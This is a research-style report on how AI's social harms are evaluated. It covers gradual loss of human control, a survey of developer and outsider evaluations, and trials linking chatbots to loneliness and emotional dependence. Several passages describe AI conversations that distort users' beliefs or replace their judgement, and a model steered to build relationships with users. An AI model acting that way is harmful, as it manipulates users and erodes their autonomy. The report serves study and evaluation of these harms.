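Gradual loss of human influence is the hardest to define precisely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) summarises the "gradual disempowerment" argument made by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, that as AI outcompetes people in the economy and culture, people matter less to how those systems run and lose the ability to steer them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as the build-up of many local decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible. A town council saves money by letting AI draft its planning decisions, and the next council does the same. Nobody votes to give up human control, and humanity has no central authority that could notice the trend and reverse it.

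But people can delegate a task without losing real power over their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars. Researchers would therefore have to distinguish delegation that helps people from delegation that displaces them. Drawing on Kulveit and colleagues, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also prioritizes finding the point at which the loss of power becomes critical and learning which remedies work. It adds that people might not notice the decline until they had already ceded authority.

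### What developers and outsiders test

The largest survey of this work is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues. The first version, from November 2025, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 sources that appeared afterwards. A later version increased the number of post-release sources to 248, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders.

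The survey covers seven types of social impact. Annotators scored every report from 0 to 3 on each type. A report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results, and 3 for enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly.

The table uses the later version's figures. Its middle column includes vague mentions. In the last column, a paper that tested ten models counts ten times.

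| Type of impact | Release reports that cover it, out of 186 | Evaluations by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, violent or culturally offensive content | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial cost of building and running the model | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Energy use and emissions | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
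| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps that developers leave, especially on bias and unequal performance. But about half of the outside evaluations concern offensive content, which is also the topic developers cover best. Outsiders have produced no evaluations concerning labellers and moderators, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

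Outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62 for detail, compared with 0.72 for developers'. This gap exaggerates the difference in care, because a release report scores zero for every impact it leaves out, while a paper on bias is in the survey only because it tests for bias. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, not how good the test was.

Developers report less than they used to, particularly on emissions and bias. Meta's reports on its early Llama models scored 3 for bias, while its Llama 4 report scored 1. However, Llama 4 still scored 3 for emissions, and the average score across all developers rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

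Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as lost jobs, inequality and declining trust. The survey therefore covers discrimination but barely covers the other four harms in the first table.

### Why developers test some harms and not others

In September 2025 the survey team also interviewed people who build models at companies and non-profits. One interviewee from a company said developers often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company considers bias to a reasonable extent but downplays it in the current political climate. Another said companies report nothing on the environment because they don't want to look bad.

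Offensive content gets more attention than other harms to society because it is easier to define and can embarrass a company, a risk that corporate risk managers already understand. Several interviewees complained that there were no meaningful tests for other harms, or that their organisation had nobody to run them. One non-profit couldn't convert its energy use into emissions because the company that rented it computers wouldn't reveal where the computers were.

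The interviews can't show how common each motive is, and weren't meant to, but the decline in emissions reporting supports what the interviewees said. Developers had published detailed figures in earlier years, so they can't have stopped because nobody knew how to produce them.

### Who studies the effects on people

Universities and non-profits do most of the outside work on social impacts. Public statisticians track employment and wages but generally don't record which AI model an employer uses. Government teams such as UK AISI's societal impacts group have studied effects on users. Others collect news reports of harm. One example is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

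Incident collections are a poor guide to slow harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that they over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. A rising count is also ambiguous, because it combines three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose, hypothetically, that use of a product triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the share of cases that journalists report rises by a third. The number of reported cases then doubles (3 × 0.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2), even though the product has become safer. The paper's example, on chatbots and self-harm, suggests that analysts can still learn something from such data if they account for changes in use, safety and reporting.

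Developers have better data. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used software that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users had Claude write all their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, which some later regretted.

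The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the rate were one in 1,000, ten million conversations would still include 10,000 such cases. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any model version, because different people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. If researchers with the developer's own records can't attribute the change to a model, an outsider is unlikely to manage it with public data.

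The users also rated these conversations higher than average. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make the problem worse, and one that looks only at customer satisfaction would see no reason to hire an evaluator.

### Why the effects are hard to attribute to a model

Parikh and colleagues compare AI to air pollution, which affects people whether or not they produce any. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may have an insurer that uses AI to decide claims. Such people make a poor comparison group for measuring AI's effects, because AI has affected them too. One person's use of AI can also change what their friends see and do, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

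A developer may also update a chatbot halfway through a year-long study, and the chatbot adapts to each user in any case. Parikh and colleagues liken short experiments to judging a person's diet from one meal in a laboratory. They suggest using sudden changes, for example by comparing users' health before and after a company alters its safety filters. An evaluator could do this for a particular model if the company disclosed what it changed and when.

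### Linking loneliness to a chatbot

A recent experiment shows that good evidence of harm can provide little evidence about a particular model. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. It randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

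The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move someone from the middle of the group to being less lonely than about 54% of it. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

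The results call for caution because participants knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers, and because more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). Emotional state and general wellbeing did not detectably improve. Still, random assignment makes the study much better evidence than a survey showing that heavy users are lonely.

OpenAI can't tell from the experiment whether to change ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues blocked all the assistants at once, so the effect may come from having any convenient source of answers. A rival's model might have the same effect, and so might a future version of ChatGPT with a completely different personality.

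Another trial has a similar limitation. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) reports that 28 days of five-minute conversations with an AI about personal issues reduced people's preference for human support by 10.3% and increased their preference for AI support by 11.6%. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the researchers varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but everyone talked to ChatGPT. The trial could therefore show that the kind of conversation matters, but not whether another company's model would have the same effect.

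To connect such a harm to a model, researchers would have to:

1. randomly assign people to models that differ in one known way;
2. keep those models unchanged for several weeks;
3. measure what happens to the people, as well as what the models write;
4. check how strongly other models show the same trait.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, so that it did more or less to build a relationship with the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also used 100 test prompts to score 100 models on how much they try to build such relationships.

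An evaluator could use this design to test new models without running a trial for each one. It would score each release on the prompts, then use the existing trial results to estimate the effect on users. This would work only if the trait affects people in much the same way whichever model has it, so the evaluator would need to check by occasionally repeating the trial with a different model.

Comparing two models directly would take far more people. With the same standard formula as for persuasion, detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations requires:

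people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570

That difference is as large as the whole effect of giving up AI for two weeks. Two similar chatbots would probably differ by less, and detecting a difference half as large would take about 6,270 people per group. Measuring each person repeatedly would reduce the number of people needed, but the test would still be too slow and expensive to run before every release.

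### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

Even if these tests were cheaper, evaluators might have no mandate to run them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that new laws focus on catastrophic risk and neglect more common harms, and that evaluators should also examine AI where people use it, including how it affects work and services and who bears the burden. The same model might need no independent check when it drafts emails but a thorough one when it screens job applicants.

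Some of the co-authors' employers, such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, could gain work from this broader approach, so the argument needs checking against the laws. Only three of the eight American laws and proposals the paper lists focus explicitly on catastrophic risk: the Illinois audit law and two federal proposals. Connecticut's pilot uses risk and harm standards set by the state, and an Ohio bill would let evaluators choose which risks to assess. However, only the three narrow measures require, or would require, regular outside assessment of leading developers or their models. The broader ones are voluntary, register auditors or commission a study. The argument therefore holds for the measures most likely to create paying clients for evaluators.

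There is a good case for evaluators to keep a narrow remit, even apart from their scarcity and the urgency of irreversible harms. Auditors need criteria that people with different politics can accept, and these are easier to find for mass deaths than for fairness or healthy relationships. Other institutions already handle many everyday harms. Courts can hear discrimination claims without knowing how a model scored before release, and governments can support unemployed workers whatever caused their job losses.

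Kalkar and colleagues agree that existing rules for an industry are sometimes enough. They also cite a survey whose respondents found independent verification useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. This supports using verification selectively, but not limiting it to catastrophes.

Both sides could get much of what they want if specialists in weapons or cyber attack tested models before release and specialists in employment or education tested the products that employers and schools buy. This would work less well for emotional dependence on a general chatbot. The developer runs that product itself, so no employer or school would commission a test, and few existing regulators have the expertise to intervene.

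### What the EU's contract should produce

The European Commission's sociotechnical contract is the clearest attempt to pay for work on these harms. Technopolis Group and its partners have until the end of 2028 to produce:

- a method for modelling the risks;
- tools for identifying and assessing them;
- a technical toolkit for checking compliance;
- a monitoring framework with regular reports;
- further evaluations when the AI Office needs them.

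Regular monitoring suits slow harms better than a single test before release. But the contract supports enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, so the team, like everyone else, will have trouble attributing harm to a particular provider. It could show that dependence on chatbots was rising across Europe and still lack the evidence to justify action against one company.

Technopolis announced the work in early 2026 but gave no publication dates and didn't say whether the regular reports would be public. The tests will stay private.

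### Which explanations fit

Some evidence supports the view that the risk is low, since the measured effect on loneliness was small and severe problems were rare in Claude's conversations. But small average effects can matter when so many people use the product. Developers' neglect of the risk is also weak evidence of safety, because some of them attribute that neglect to politics and reputation.

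Job losses, damage to public knowledge and gradual loss of human influence are hard to evaluate independently, mainly because they are hard to measure. Researchers may detect a change, as they did with loneliness, but they can't yet say how much of it a particular model caused. Discrimination is much easier to measure, and outsiders have published hundreds of detailed evaluations of it.

A lack of funders seems a more likely explanation for why discrimination and emotional dependence have no specialist evaluator. Usable methods exist, but no independent organisation with a permanent team seems to apply them to each leading model and get the results to the people deciding whether to release it. A donor could probably create a specialist organisation in either area. It would still need developers to disclose changes to their models and, for some questions, to share usage records.

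Developers said in interviews that they test when customers, profits or regulators give them a reason, which also supports the view that clients are missing. The Commission's contract fits that view too, but the Technopolis team will become a specialist evaluator only if it tests leading models and the AI Office uses the results.

No evaluator could usefully tell a buyer whether one model is reducing humanity's influence, because the loss would come from millions of decisions about how to use many models. A public body that recorded each year which decisions people still make for themselves would be more useful than another model evaluator.
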